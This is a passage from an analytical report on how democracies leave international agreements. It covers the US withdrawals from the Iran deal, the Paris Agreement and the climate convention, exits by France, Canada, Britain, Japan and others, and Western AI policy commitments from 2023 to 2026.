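The American withdrawal directly caused the return of American sanctions and most of the fall in Iran's oil sales. It almost certainly also caused Iran's first breaches, since Iran had kept to the limits until then and gave the withdrawal as its reason.

It is harder to judge how much the US withdrawal contributed to the later escalation. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% after the killing of Fakhrizadeh, and to 60% after the explosion at Natanz. Israel had always opposed the deal and might have carried out such attacks anyway, though the diplomatic risk would have been greater if the United States had still been in the deal and Iran had still been complying. The dispute over undeclared sites grew mainly out of nuclear work that Iran had hidden long before 2015, so it would probably have arisen even without the withdrawal.

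The wars of 2025 and 2026 are less directly linked to the American withdrawal. They also followed the failed talks, the fighting after October 2023 that weakened Iran's allies Hamas and Hezbollah, and the Israeli and American governments' own decisions to attack. But Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% was a main justification for the strikes of June 2025, and Iran could not have accumulated it under inspection while keeping to the deal's 3.67% limit. The withdrawal therefore made war more likely, though several later decisions could still have prevented it.

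## Two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement

Five months after the Iran deal, the Obama administration agreed to another commitment that could not have won 67 votes in the Senate. The Paris Agreement on climate change, unlike the Iran deal, is a binding treaty in international law, but its negotiators limited the binding duties so that an American president could accept it without Senate approval. Donald Trump has since taken the United States out of it twice. In 2026 he also gave notice of leaving the UN climate convention, the older treaty under which the agreement was made.

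### Avoiding a Senate vote

Seven months before the Paris conference, *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement* (Bodansky, 2015) examined what a president could accept without Congress. It concluded that a legally binding emissions target would probably have to go to the Senate. When the Senate considered the UN climate convention in 1992, the first Bush administration said it expected to submit any later protocol with binding targets for Senate approval.

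A president would have a much stronger legal case for joining alone if the new duties were procedural, such as submitting a national plan, reporting on it and letting others review it. The Constitution lets presidents communicate with foreign governments, and the Clean Air Act already let the government regulate carbon dioxide. The 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved, also required countries to make climate plans and report on them. Bodansky added that a withdrawal clause would strengthen the president's authority to join alone, because the decision would then constrain a successor less.

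The Paris Agreement of 12 December 2015 largely fits this description. Every party must prepare a plan to limit its emissions, called a nationally determined contribution. It must update the plan every five years and report on its progress. Each party chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. The United States chose a target of cutting its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025.

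The European Union wanted binding targets like those in the Kyoto Protocol. Werksman, one of its lead negotiators, wrote in *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2020) that the parties weakened the agreement's legal character partly to accommodate American domestic politics. He recalled that in 2013 they settled on the word "contributions" instead of "commitments" because it was "devoid of meaning".

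On the last afternoon in Paris, the Americans noticed that the final text said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emissions targets, where earlier drafts had said "should". Friedman (2015) reported in *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* that Secretary of State John Kerry refused to support the agreement unless the word was changed back, because "shall" would have made the cuts binding and sent the deal to the Senate. The French hosts called it a clerical error, and a clerk read out the correction in a list of typographical fixes. A Malaysian negotiator complained that "the U.S. gets what it wants". In the comments on Opinio Juris' *Is the Paris Agreement Historic?* (2015), Bodansky wrote that the change let Obama join without the Senate but otherwise made little practical difference, since other countries would criticize a rich country without a target whichever word the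 text used.

Werksman believed that treaties are more likely to survive a change of government if more than one branch of government has ratified them. Obama accepted the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without seeking approval from Congress, so his successor could also leave without its approval.

### Article 28 and the election calendar

Article 28 of the agreement sets two delays. A party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for that party, and the withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump's first election. The United States could therefore leave no earlier than 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. The climate convention has the same two delays.

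| | First Paris exit | Second Paris exit | Climate convention exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force for the United States from | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 | 21 March 1994 |
| Trump announces exit | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 | 7 January 2026 |
| Formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
| Exit takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 | 27 February 2027 |
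| Return | 19 February 2021 | None so far | |

When Trump announced the first exit, he claimed the agreement would cost the country $3 trillion and 6.5 million jobs. His administration gave notice on the first day it could. Joe Biden won the election the day before the exit took effect, and he signed the document to rejoin on his first day in office. The United States became a party again 30 days later, after 107 days outside the agreement.

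The two delays add up to four years, the length of a presidential term, and in 2016 they happened to begin just before a new term did. That gave voters a chance to replace the president before his withdrawal could have much legal effect. But Trump could have left sooner by withdrawing from the climate convention, which would also have ended American membership of the Paris Agreement (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The convention's three-year bar on withdrawal had expired long before, so the United States could have been out of both treaties by 2018. The delay therefore lasted the full four years partly because the administration chose the slower route. Several of Trump's senior advisers, including his secretary of state, had wanted to stay in the agreement.

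The second exit was much quicker. Even if rejoining had restarted the three-year ban on withdrawal, it would have expired in February 2024. On his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14162, which directed the withdrawal and declared that it would take effect as soon as the United States notified the United Nations. The depositary's notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), instead applied the full year that Article 28 requires, but no presidential election fell within that year. A ban that runs only from the date of joining can delay the first hostile successor but not later ones. A four-year notice period would have delayed each successor equally.

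The delays also kept the United States in the agreement formally, but did less to keep it participating. In 2017 Trump said at once that he would stop pursuing the American target and stop paying into the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to warming. American diplomats kept negotiating during his first term and helped complete the agreement's detailed rules, but they stopped attending the negotiations in his second.

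### The memorandum of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists some central institutions, including the climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. It also lists the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their arms trade, and the International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Other bodies on the list are obscure, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Trump said his review of further findings was continuing.

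The United States is leaving fewer than 66 treaties, because many of the 66 bodies are forums or UN offices with no treaty to leave. Any UN member can take part in the IPCC, for example, so a government can only stop participating. For UN bodies, the memorandum defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* noted that this was not quite a statement that the United States would formally leave the climate convention.

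Trump's administration gave formal notice seven weeks later. No country had withdrawn from the convention before. Trump had told The New York Times the day after signing the memorandum that he did not "need international law", but his administration still followed the convention's exit procedure. He could revoke the notice until 27 February 2027 but had shown no sign of doing so by early December 2026.

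### Can a president leave alone, and can another return?

American courts have not settled whether a president may withdraw from a treaty that the Senate approved. According to Just Security, the prevailing view among American lawyers is that he may if the withdrawal is lawful under international law and neither Congress nor the Senate has restricted it. The withdrawal from the climate convention meets both conditions.

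Nevitt and Patel applied a framework from Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 Supreme Court opinion to the exit. Under that framework, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the division of power is uncertain. Opponents of the exit could cite the Senate's 1992 approval as evidence that Congress opposes leaving, but a vote to join a treaty is weak evidence of what Congress now thinks about leaving it. Nevitt and Patel therefore expected a court to place the exit in that zone, if it ruled at all.

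Congress could object more clearly, as it did when it restricted withdrawal from NATO. Sue Biniaz, a lawyer who helped to design the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* that Congress could pass a similar law for the climate convention, though lawyers would dispute whether it was constitutional. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will have about eight weeks to pass such a law before the exit takes effect, but it has little chance because Trump could veto it.

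To bring the United States back, a future president would have to rejoin the climate convention, which takes 90 days, and then the Paris Agreement, which takes another 30, because only parties to the convention can belong to the agreement. Experts disagree about whether the Constitution requires a new Senate vote to rejoin the convention. Nevitt and Patel think the Senate's 1992 consent still counts. They follow Jean Galbraith, a law professor, who argues that the resolution did not limit consent to a single period of membership and remains valid unless the Senate repeals it. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that another Senate vote would be necessary and that there was therefore "no way back now".

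Galbraith's argument seems stronger, and Biniaz and the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway agree with it. Hathaway noted that presidents had rejoined the International Labour Organization and UNESCO without a new vote. These precedents are imperfect, because Congress had authorized American membership of both by ordinary legislation, not by a two-thirds vote of the Senate. No court has tested the theory. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 with a signature, but the next Democratic president who tries to rejoin may face a lawsuit.

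### What the exits changed in the United States

American emissions have not closely followed the country's membership in the agreement. They rose in 2018, fell in 2019 and dropped sharply during the pandemic. In 2020, the year of the first exit, they were roughly a fifth below their 2005 level. In 2025 they rose by 133 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, more than in any other country, according to UN figures in KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The UN attributed the increase to higher demand for electricity and a recovery in coal power.

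The United States was still a party to the Paris Agreement throughout 2025, so the formal exit cannot explain that year's rise in emissions. 2025 was also the target year for Obama's promised cut of 26–28%, and the country fell well short. Missing the target broke no legal duty. However, the United States did openly break a legal duty that year, while still a party to the climate convention, by failing to send its mandatory emissions report, as Just Security noted.

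Domestic decisions probably matter more for future emissions than either withdrawal. In 2025 Congress cut short many of the clean-energy tax credits it had passed under Biden. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for limiting them under the Clean Air Act. Neither step required leaving a treaty. The repeal may also make it slightly harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement, because the power to regulate carbon dioxide was one of the legal grounds on which Obama could accept it without Senate approval.

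The withdrawals affected climate finance more directly. Obama and Biden together pledged $6 billion to the Green Climate Fund and paid $2 billion. The Trump administration cancelled the other $4 billion, and in January 2026 it gave up the American seat on the fund's board. The United States had also normally supplied about 22% of the core budget of the climate convention's secretariat. Michael Bloomberg, the American billionaire and UN climate envoy, and other donors promised to replace that money, which is far less than the $4 billion the Green Climate Fund lost.

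States and cities tried to make up for the federal withdrawal. After the first announcement, several governors formed the U.S. Climate Alliance to pursue the Paris goals, and by July 2019 it had 24 member states with more than half of the country's population. Texas, the state with the highest emissions, was not a member. In November 2026 some 120 governors, mayors and other American officials and business leaders attended the UN climate conference in Turkey, though Trump had sent no delegation. States can pass their own climate laws, but they cannot join the agreement or replace most federal rules and spending.

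### Did other countries follow?

No other country had left the Paris Agreement when the second American exit took effect, according to *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026). After the United States first announced in 2017 that it would leave, Nicaragua and Syria, the last two holdouts, joined.

*Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), projected that warming would reach 2.3–2.5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 if countries carried out their pledges, and 2.8°C if they only continued their existing policies. It estimated that the American exit would add about 0.1°C to the projection based on pledges. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* cited the same report's estimate that the pledges would cut global emissions in 2035 to 12–15% below their 2019 level with the United States included, but only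 9–11% without it.

In October 2026 UNEP raised its warming projection based on pledges to about 2.6°C, citing the American exit and revised data on past emissions. Its projection based on existing policies stayed at about 2.8°C. The increase therefore arose partly because UNEP stopped counting an American pledge that the Trump administration had already abandoned, and the exit did not by itself increase emissions.

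These projections leave out any effect on other governments' willingness to act, which is harder to measure. In *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, Gelles and Friedman (2026) found that several governments had weakened their climate policies. The European Union softened its plan to phase out gasoline cars, New Zealand lowered its methane target, and Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge and a planned cap on oil and gas emissions. Britain and Japan continued with their plans to cut emissions. Nepal's finance minister thought that American withdrawal made other countries retreat as well.

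He may be right, but these governments also had their own reasons. Canada's carbon charge, for instance, had become deeply unpopular before Trump returned to office. Emissions data show little sign of a general retreat so far. UNEP found that every other economy in the top 20 either cut its emissions in 2025 or slowed their growth. But those figures mostly reflect earlier decisions, so a later effect is still possible.

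Some of the other parties were relieved that the Americans had stayed away, and the administration's conduct elsewhere suggests why. In 2025 it threatened countries with tariffs and visa restrictions if they backed a plan at the International Maritime Organization to cut emissions from ships. The members postponed the plan. The threats arguably did more damage than leaving the Paris Agreement, but a count of withdrawals would omit them because the United States has not left the organization.

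### Why the agreement survived

The Paris Agreement has survived two withdrawals by the United States, which has emitted more greenhouse gas than any other country in history. Its defenders can reasonably see this as a sign of strength. Depledge thought that an American exit ten years earlier would have been a serious threat, but that the world was now well on its way to cleaner energy. The agreement's design also helped, because each country sets its own plan and one departure does not change what the others must do. The remaining parties did not have to rescue the agreement. By contrast, Kyoto's remaining members had to make concessions to get Russia to ratify after the United States refused to join, and Iran lost most of what it had been promised when the United States left the nuclear deal.

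A less flattering explanation is that members have little reason to leave. A government that finds its target too expensive can miss it without breaking the agreement, as the United States did in 2025. The governments that weakened their policies in 2025 and 2026 all remained parties. The agreement had never required Trump to cut emissions, so his withdrawals gained him little legal freedom and made more sense as a message to his voters.

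This second explanation accounts for more of the evidence. Membership mostly demands little, so the absence of other exits is not impressive. The light duties did make it possible for the United States to join at all and to return a month after Biden took office. Under a stricter agreement, the other members would have had to keep paying for cuts after the Americans left, while a large competitor did not, and the Paris Agreement has never put them under that much pressure.

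## Treaty exits by other democracies

Several democracies besides the United States have openly left major agreements, usually under governments with a majority in parliament. Most of the exits described so far were American, and on their own they might reflect American politics more than democracy.

| Exit | Notice required | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| France from NATO's headquarters protocol | One year | March 1966 | 1 April 1967 |
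| Canada from the Kyoto Protocol | One year | 15 December 2011 | 15 December 2012 |
| Britain from the European Union | Two years, unless all members agree to more | 29 March 2017 | 31 January 2020 |
| Japan from the whaling convention | By 1 January, to leave on 30 June | 26 December 2018 | 30 June 2019 |
| European Union from the Energy Charter Treaty | One year | June 2024 | 28 June 2025 |
| Lithuania from the cluster munitions convention | Six months | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
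| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from the landmine convention | Six months | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland from the landmine convention | Six months | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland from the landmine convention | Six months | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

### France and NATO's military command

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 gave members no right to leave for the first 20 years. On 7 March 1966, President Charles de Gaulle announced a partial exit instead, in *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*. France would remain in the alliance and fight beside its allies if they were attacked, but it would take its forces out of NATO's integrated commands, the multinational headquarters that were to direct allied forces in a war. It also wanted foreign forces off its territory.

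Four days later the French Government (1966) told its allies that the threat to Europe was less imminent than in 1949 and that France was acquiring nuclear weapons, which it could not place under joint command. It said it had not proposed negotiations because the allies all seemed to favor the status quo. The U.S. Government (1966) replied that it had invited French proposals for several years and could not understand why France thought agreement impossible.

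Vaisse (2009) attributed France's exit to its failure to reform NATO from within. In 1958 de Gaulle proposed that France, Britain and the United States run the alliance together, but the proposal failed. According to Schmidt, the American ambassador in Paris, Charles Bohlen, thought it had been a ruse to shift the blame for leaving. De Gaulle had said in February 1958, months before the proposal, that he would quit NATO if he governed France, which gives Bohlen's suspicion some support.

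France could end the protocol on allied headquarters by giving notice, but four agreements with the United States, on air bases, a depot, a headquarters and a pipeline, were to last as long as the North Atlantic Treaty unless both governments agreed to end them earlier. France wanted the Americans out by April 1967. The United States would consent to ending the agreements early only if France accepted a year of consultation and, if that failed, another year's notice. But it was not going to keep troops in an allied country that wanted them gone. It promised to remove its facilities as promptly as possible, and had largely done so by the French deadline.

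The move involved about 75,000 Americans, and the U.S. defense secretary estimated its cost at $175–275 million. NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium. President Johnson ordered his officials to avoid recriminations, but some of them pressed West Germany to let French troops stay there only on terms that France could not accept. The West German chancellor compared de Gaulle's broken agreements to Hitler's.

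De Gaulle came to power in June 1958 through a crisis over Algeria, not by winning an election about NATO. He withdrew France's Mediterranean fleet from NATO command in 1959 and announced France's exit from the integrated command three months after winning re-election in December 1965. The allies had been preparing for the exit since the summer of 1965. Many of them expected France to return once he left office, and their treaty-making with France did recover by 1972. But the next four presidents, including the Socialist François Mitterrand, kept France out of the integrated command. France returned only in April 2009, under Nicolas Sarkozy.

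### Canada and Kyoto

Canada's Liberal government ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002. The government promised that emissions over 2008–2012 would average 6% below their 1990 level, but emissions kept rising. Stephen Harper, whose Conservatives won the January 2006 election, had once called Kyoto a socialist scheme. His government soon said Canada could not meet the target.

Harper did not yet have a majority, and in 2007 the opposition parties passed a law requiring him to produce a plan for complying with the Kyoto Protocol. His government published plans but conceded in them that Canada would miss the target. He won a majority in May 2011 and gave notice of withdrawal that December, when Canadian emissions were roughly 17% above their 1990 level. His environment minister, Peter Kent, said that complying would mean buying about $14 billion of foreign credits, and complained that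 the protocol did not cover the United States or China. The American refusal to ratify had made the target harder to defend in Canada, whose companies compete with American ones.

Canada's exit from Kyoto took effect 16 days before the end of the treaty's emissions measurement period. A country that finished above its target was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus a penalty of 30%. Canada left before anyone could formally calculate its excess. It had openly been heading for a breach for years and used the withdrawal clause to avoid the consequences.

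Daniel Turp, a law professor and former member of parliament, argued in court that Canada's government needed Parliament's approval to leave the Kyoto Protocol. The Federal Court disagreed in 2012, and Parliament, now with a Conservative majority, repealed the 2007 Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act.

Canada's change of government explains its formal withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol better than it explains the missed target. Emissions had also risen under the Liberals, and a Liberal government would probably have missed the target but stayed in the protocol. No other country withdrew. Japan and Russia refused new targets for after 2012 but remained parties. When the Liberals returned to power in 2015, they joined the Paris Agreement but did not rejoin Kyoto.

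### Japan and whaling

Japan joined the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1951. The convention's members, meeting as the International Whaling Commission, voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. A member could exempt itself by objecting. Norway objected and still hunts whales as a member. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds.

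Japan then continued hunting whales under an exception for scientific research, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic permits were not for scientific research. Japan resumed the hunt with a smaller program. In September 2018 it again asked the International Whaling Commission to allow some commercial whaling and lost the vote 41 to 27. It announced its withdrawal three months later.

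No election changed Japanese policy. The Liberal Democratic Party had governed for nearly all of the preceding six decades and had supported whaling throughout. In *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, Weyrauch (2021) cites Mingtao Shi, who traces the government's position to domestic supporters of whaling. These supporters had influential allies, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's constituency included Shimonoseki, a whaling port.

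Japan left the whaling convention because it no longer offered what Japan wanted. The founders had meant to manage whaling so that the industry could continue, but most members now wanted to end whaling. Japan began commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019 and gave up its Antarctic hunt, which had relied on a research exception open only to members. Its total catch fell, as most members wanted, but they lost what legal control they had over how many whales Japan kills.

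### Britain and the two-year clock

In January 2013 David Cameron, the British prime minister, promised a referendum on European Union membership if his Conservatives won the next election. He hoped to settle a long quarrel in his party and to stop voters defecting to a smaller party that wanted to leave. They won in 2015, and in June 2016 the country voted to leave by 51.9% to 48.1%. Cameron had campaigned to stay, and so had most organized business. Weyrauch cites a survey of 773 members of the Confederation of British Industry in which 80% thought remaining was the best option and 5% preferred leaving.

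British ministers can usually end treaties themselves. In January 2017, however, the UK Supreme Court ruled that they needed an act of Parliament to give notice of leaving the EU, because leaving would remove rights that people held under British law. The ruling did not slow the exit much, since the House of Commons passed the act by 494 votes to 122. American courts have avoided making a comparable ruling.

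Article 50 of the EU's founding treaty gives a departing member two years to negotiate the terms. If there is no agreement by then, its membership ends unless every other member agrees to an extension. The EU refused to negotiate before Britain gave notice, so Prime Minister Theresa May had to start the two-year period without knowing what terms she could get.

The deadline weakened Britain's position because leaving without a deal would have hurt Britain most. It sold nearly half of its exports to the EU, and no single member depended that much on the British market, except perhaps Ireland. The other members also refused to discuss trade until there was enough progress on Britain's unpaid bills, the rights of citizens living abroad and the Irish border. May accepted this on the first day of talks, nearly three months into the two years. She had spent some of that time on an election in which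 she lost her majority.

The negotiators finished a deal in November 2018, four months before the deadline. May expected the approaching deadline to frighten members of Parliament into accepting it. But some opponents wanted a cleaner break and others wanted to cancel the exit, and both groups thought rejecting the deal might get them what they wanted. The Commons voted it down by 432 to 202 in January 2019 and twice more by the end of March.

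The other members did not want a disorderly exit either, so they extended the deadline three times. The EU's top court had ruled that Britain could revoke its notice without their consent, but that was politically impossible for May. Boris Johnson replaced her, changed the arrangements for Northern Ireland, won a large majority in December 2019 and took Britain out the next month.

The same party governed Britain from the referendum to its exit from the EU, so this was not a case of electoral turnover. The governing party had promised the referendum to try to win an election. The opposition Labour Party took office in July 2024 after promising voters not to rejoin.

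In September 2020, within months of the exit agreement, Johnson's government proposed a law overriding parts of it. A minister told the Commons that this would break international law in a "specific and limited way". Because the government announced the breach in parliament before committing it, its partners had time to object. It dropped the clauses that December after reaching an understanding with the EU.

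### The Energy Charter Treaty and its sunset clause

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investment in energy. Western governments wanted the treaty mainly to make it safe for their companies to invest in the former Soviet Union. If a member state treats an investor unfairly, the investor can claim compensation through international arbitration. Investors brought many of these cases against Western European governments, first over cuts to solar subsidies and later over limits on coal, oil and gas.

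In June 2022 the treaty's members drafted a reform that would have let the EU stop protecting fossil-fuel investments, with a delay of about ten years for existing ones. Several EU governments thought this too slow and announced that they would leave, including conservative Poland and Socialist-led Spain as well as France, Germany and the Netherlands. Britain decided to leave in February 2024, and the EU itself gave notice that June. These governments had come to see the treaty as a bad bargain because it now exposed them to claims over their own climate policies. Their politics differed so much that elections can hardly be the main explanation for the exits.

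Under Article 47, investments made before a member leaves the treaty stay protected for 20 years after its exit. For the EU, this protection lasts until June 2045. Lawyers call this provision a sunset clause, though elsewhere the phrase usually means that a rule expires on a fixed date.

Italy had already faced a claim under the sunset clause. Its withdrawal took effect on 1 January 2016, and soon afterward it refused to let Rockhopper, a British company, develop an oil field off its Adriatic coast. Rockhopper brought a claim in 2017, and in 2022 arbitrators awarded it €190 million plus interest. Another panel annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the sunset clause.

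Supporters of the reform therefore had a good argument that staying would have ended protection for old fossil-fuel projects sooner than leaving. Governments that left could answer that other members still had to ratify the reform, while withdrawal would certainly end protection for new projects. The EU and nearly all its members have also declared that the treaty does not allow an investor from one EU country to sue another EU country, but arbitrators have mostly rejected that argument. The declaration does not affect investors from outside the EU, such as Japan or Switzerland, who can still sue.

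A sunset clause protects people who acted on a government's promise before the government withdrew. This one is effective because private investors can enforce it. If a state refuses to pay an award, they can ask courts in other countries to seize its property. A clause that kept a weapons limit in force after a withdrawal would have no such investors to enforce it.

### The landmine convention

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. By 2025 it had 166 parties, but Russia, China and the United States had never joined.

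On 18 March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban convention, Liang (2025) reported in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. Finland followed in April. All five countries border Russia, and they gave notice that summer. The convention's president, Ichikawa (2025), said in *Statement by the 22MSP President* that these were the first withdrawals from the convention. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter many small explosives.

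The five governments gave much the same reason. In its notice, which the United Nations circulated as *Poland* (2025), the Polish government called the convention vital but argued that hostile states might exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". It did not accuse any party to the convention of cheating, and Russia, which was not a party, had no obligations under it.

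Russia already had the world's largest stockpile of these mines and was outside the convention when its neighbors joined. The three Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, when they were also entering NATO and the EU, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012. They later came to think a Russian attack was more likely, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they saw how effective mines could be. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes how dense Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive.

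The withdrawals had support from nearly every major party, so a different election result would have changed very little. Lithuania's parliament voted 107 to 0 to leave, according to Meduza's *Lithuanian parliament votes to withdraw from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Finland's voted 157 to 18, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland’s lawmakers vote to leave land mine treaty; boosts defenses against Russia*. Poland's government and its main opposition party agree on little, but the lower house voted 413 to 15, according to Meduza's *Polish lawmakers vote to withdraw from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Latvia had the largest share of votes against of these four, at 66 to 14, and all 14 came from two parties, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention under a conservative-led government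 and the landmine convention under one led by Social Democrats.

### A clause that encouraged early exit

The convention's withdrawal clause, Article 20, also affected the timing. It requires six months' notice, but a country at war when the six months end remains a party until the war is over. The drafters wanted to keep armies from laying mines during a war, when they would be most tempted to.

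Ukraine joined in 2005 and, under this rule, could not leave while fighting Russia, though it was using mines. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, arguing that nobody could have foreseen such a war when it joined. Delval and Rogers doubt that this argument works, since the convention exists to restrain the use of mines in war. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the other parties rejected the suspension that December.

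Russia's other neighbors left the treaty while they were at peace and still could. The rule against leaving during a war was meant to keep countries in, but it gave these neighbors a reason to leave before a war started. The rule restrained Ukraine legally but did not stop it from using mines.

Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, called it "remarkably bad faith" to leave the convention when a conflict might be near (quoted in Mines Action Canada, 2025). She has a point, because a limit on how countries fight does little good if they drop it once fighting looks likely. But the five countries followed the convention's withdrawal procedure and explained their reasons publicly. They also had a serious argument for leaving, since their forces might have to hold a long border against a larger army that uses mines freely.

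The military effect is still uncertain. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania plan to lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting breaks out, according to Delval and Rogers. Abramson reported that Finland, Lithuania and Poland intended to start producing new mines. For the remaining parties, the exits have so far mostly damaged the norm against mines. At their meeting in December 2025, they expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered this response too weak. Almost a year later, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) warned that new use and production of mines were undermining the ban.

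### Elections, threats and failing bargains

These cases show that democracies other than the United States also leave treaties openly. We can't tell from them how common open exit is among democracies, because each case was included because a country left. They suggest that elections played a smaller role in exits outside the United States.

Canada's exit is the only one that clearly depended on one party replacing another, and even there the target was already becoming hard to meet. In Britain the referendum came out of an election campaign, but the governing party stayed in office. Japan and the countries that left the Energy Charter Treaty had concluded that an old agreement no longer served them. France and the states that left the landmine treaty both cited a change in the threat. De Gaulle thought Europe had become safe enough for France to loosen its military ties, while Russia's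 neighbors thought it had become too dangerous to go without mines.

The other democracies have also been slower to reverse themselves than the United States, which joined the Paris Agreement, left, rejoined and left again within ten years. France took 43 years to return to NATO's integrated command, and new governments in Canada and Britain declined to undo their predecessors' exits. This may be little comfort to partners that wanted them to stay, but those partners at least knew what to expect. They usually had long warning of the exit, too. De Gaulle had been complaining about NATO for eight years, and Japan had contested the whaling ban for more than thirty.

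The landmine exits are the most troubling of these cases for arms restraint. The political parties in Finland and Poland agreed that it was time to leave the convention. A government can guard against a partner's elections by following the polls, talking to the opposition and seeking cross-party support, but those steps would not have kept either country in. More careful compliance by the other members would not have prevented the exits either, because the danger came from a country outside the convention.

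An agreement on AI could face the same pressure if a capable rival stayed out. Finke's example of a changed circumstance is a non-member gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members, which closely resembles the position of Russia's neighbors. Including every leading AI power would reduce that risk, though members could still come to fear one another more than they did when they signed. The remaining members of the landmine treaty mostly had no reason to fear Finnish or Polish mines, so they could stay in after those countries left. An AI agreement might lack that advantage, because if one of two rivals abandoned a limit on AI, the other would probably have to follow.

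## Western commitments on AI from 2023 to 2026

Western governments have made many promises about AI since 2023, but few are binding under international law. The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in September 2024. It does not cover national defense, and it lets each party decide how to apply it to private companies. Joe Biden's administration signed two months before Donald Trump won the presidency again, and the United States has not ratified the convention.

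Nearly all the other promises were political commitments or domestic rules.

### The executive order of October 2023

Biden's most important AI policy was an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies, dated 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial production, to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order did not limit what companies could train, but a government that agreed to cap training compute would need the same information, so the reporting could have been a first step toward complying with such an agreement.

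Congress never passed a separate law imposing these duties. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized it.

Other governments had no legal grounds to complain, because the United States had promised them nothing in the order. But Biden's administration had presented it abroad as a sign that the United States took the risks seriously. Vice President Kamala Harris promoted it in London two days after Biden signed it, as Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety.

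### Summits and safety institutes

At that summit, held at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States, Britain and China. They promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but accepted no limits on AI.

About 60 countries, again including China, signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government objected that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not address national security enough. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government since Bletchley, but Britain's objection, unlike Vance's, was partly that the statement was too weak.

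Britain and the United States did not break the Bletchley declaration by refusing to sign the Paris statement, which was a separate text. The Paris statement contained little about catastrophic risk, so Britain's refusal is only weak evidence that it had lost interest in the subject. The American refusal fitted a wider change of policy.

That change also affected the American AI Safety Institute, which Harris had announced in London to test advanced models and develop safety standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used safety as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. The center would still test American models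 under voluntary agreements with their developers. The government therefore kept much of its ability to evaluate dangerous models, but stopped presenting this as preparation for common international rules.

Britain's Labour government kept the AI institute it inherited from the Conservatives and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Before the 2024 election, Labour had also promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

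### Military principles and the United Nations

In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the military use of AI and invited other countries to endorse it, and more than 50 did. The declaration called on armed forces to test their AI systems, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential ones, and be able to switch off systems that behaved in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the version other countries endorsed that November left this out.

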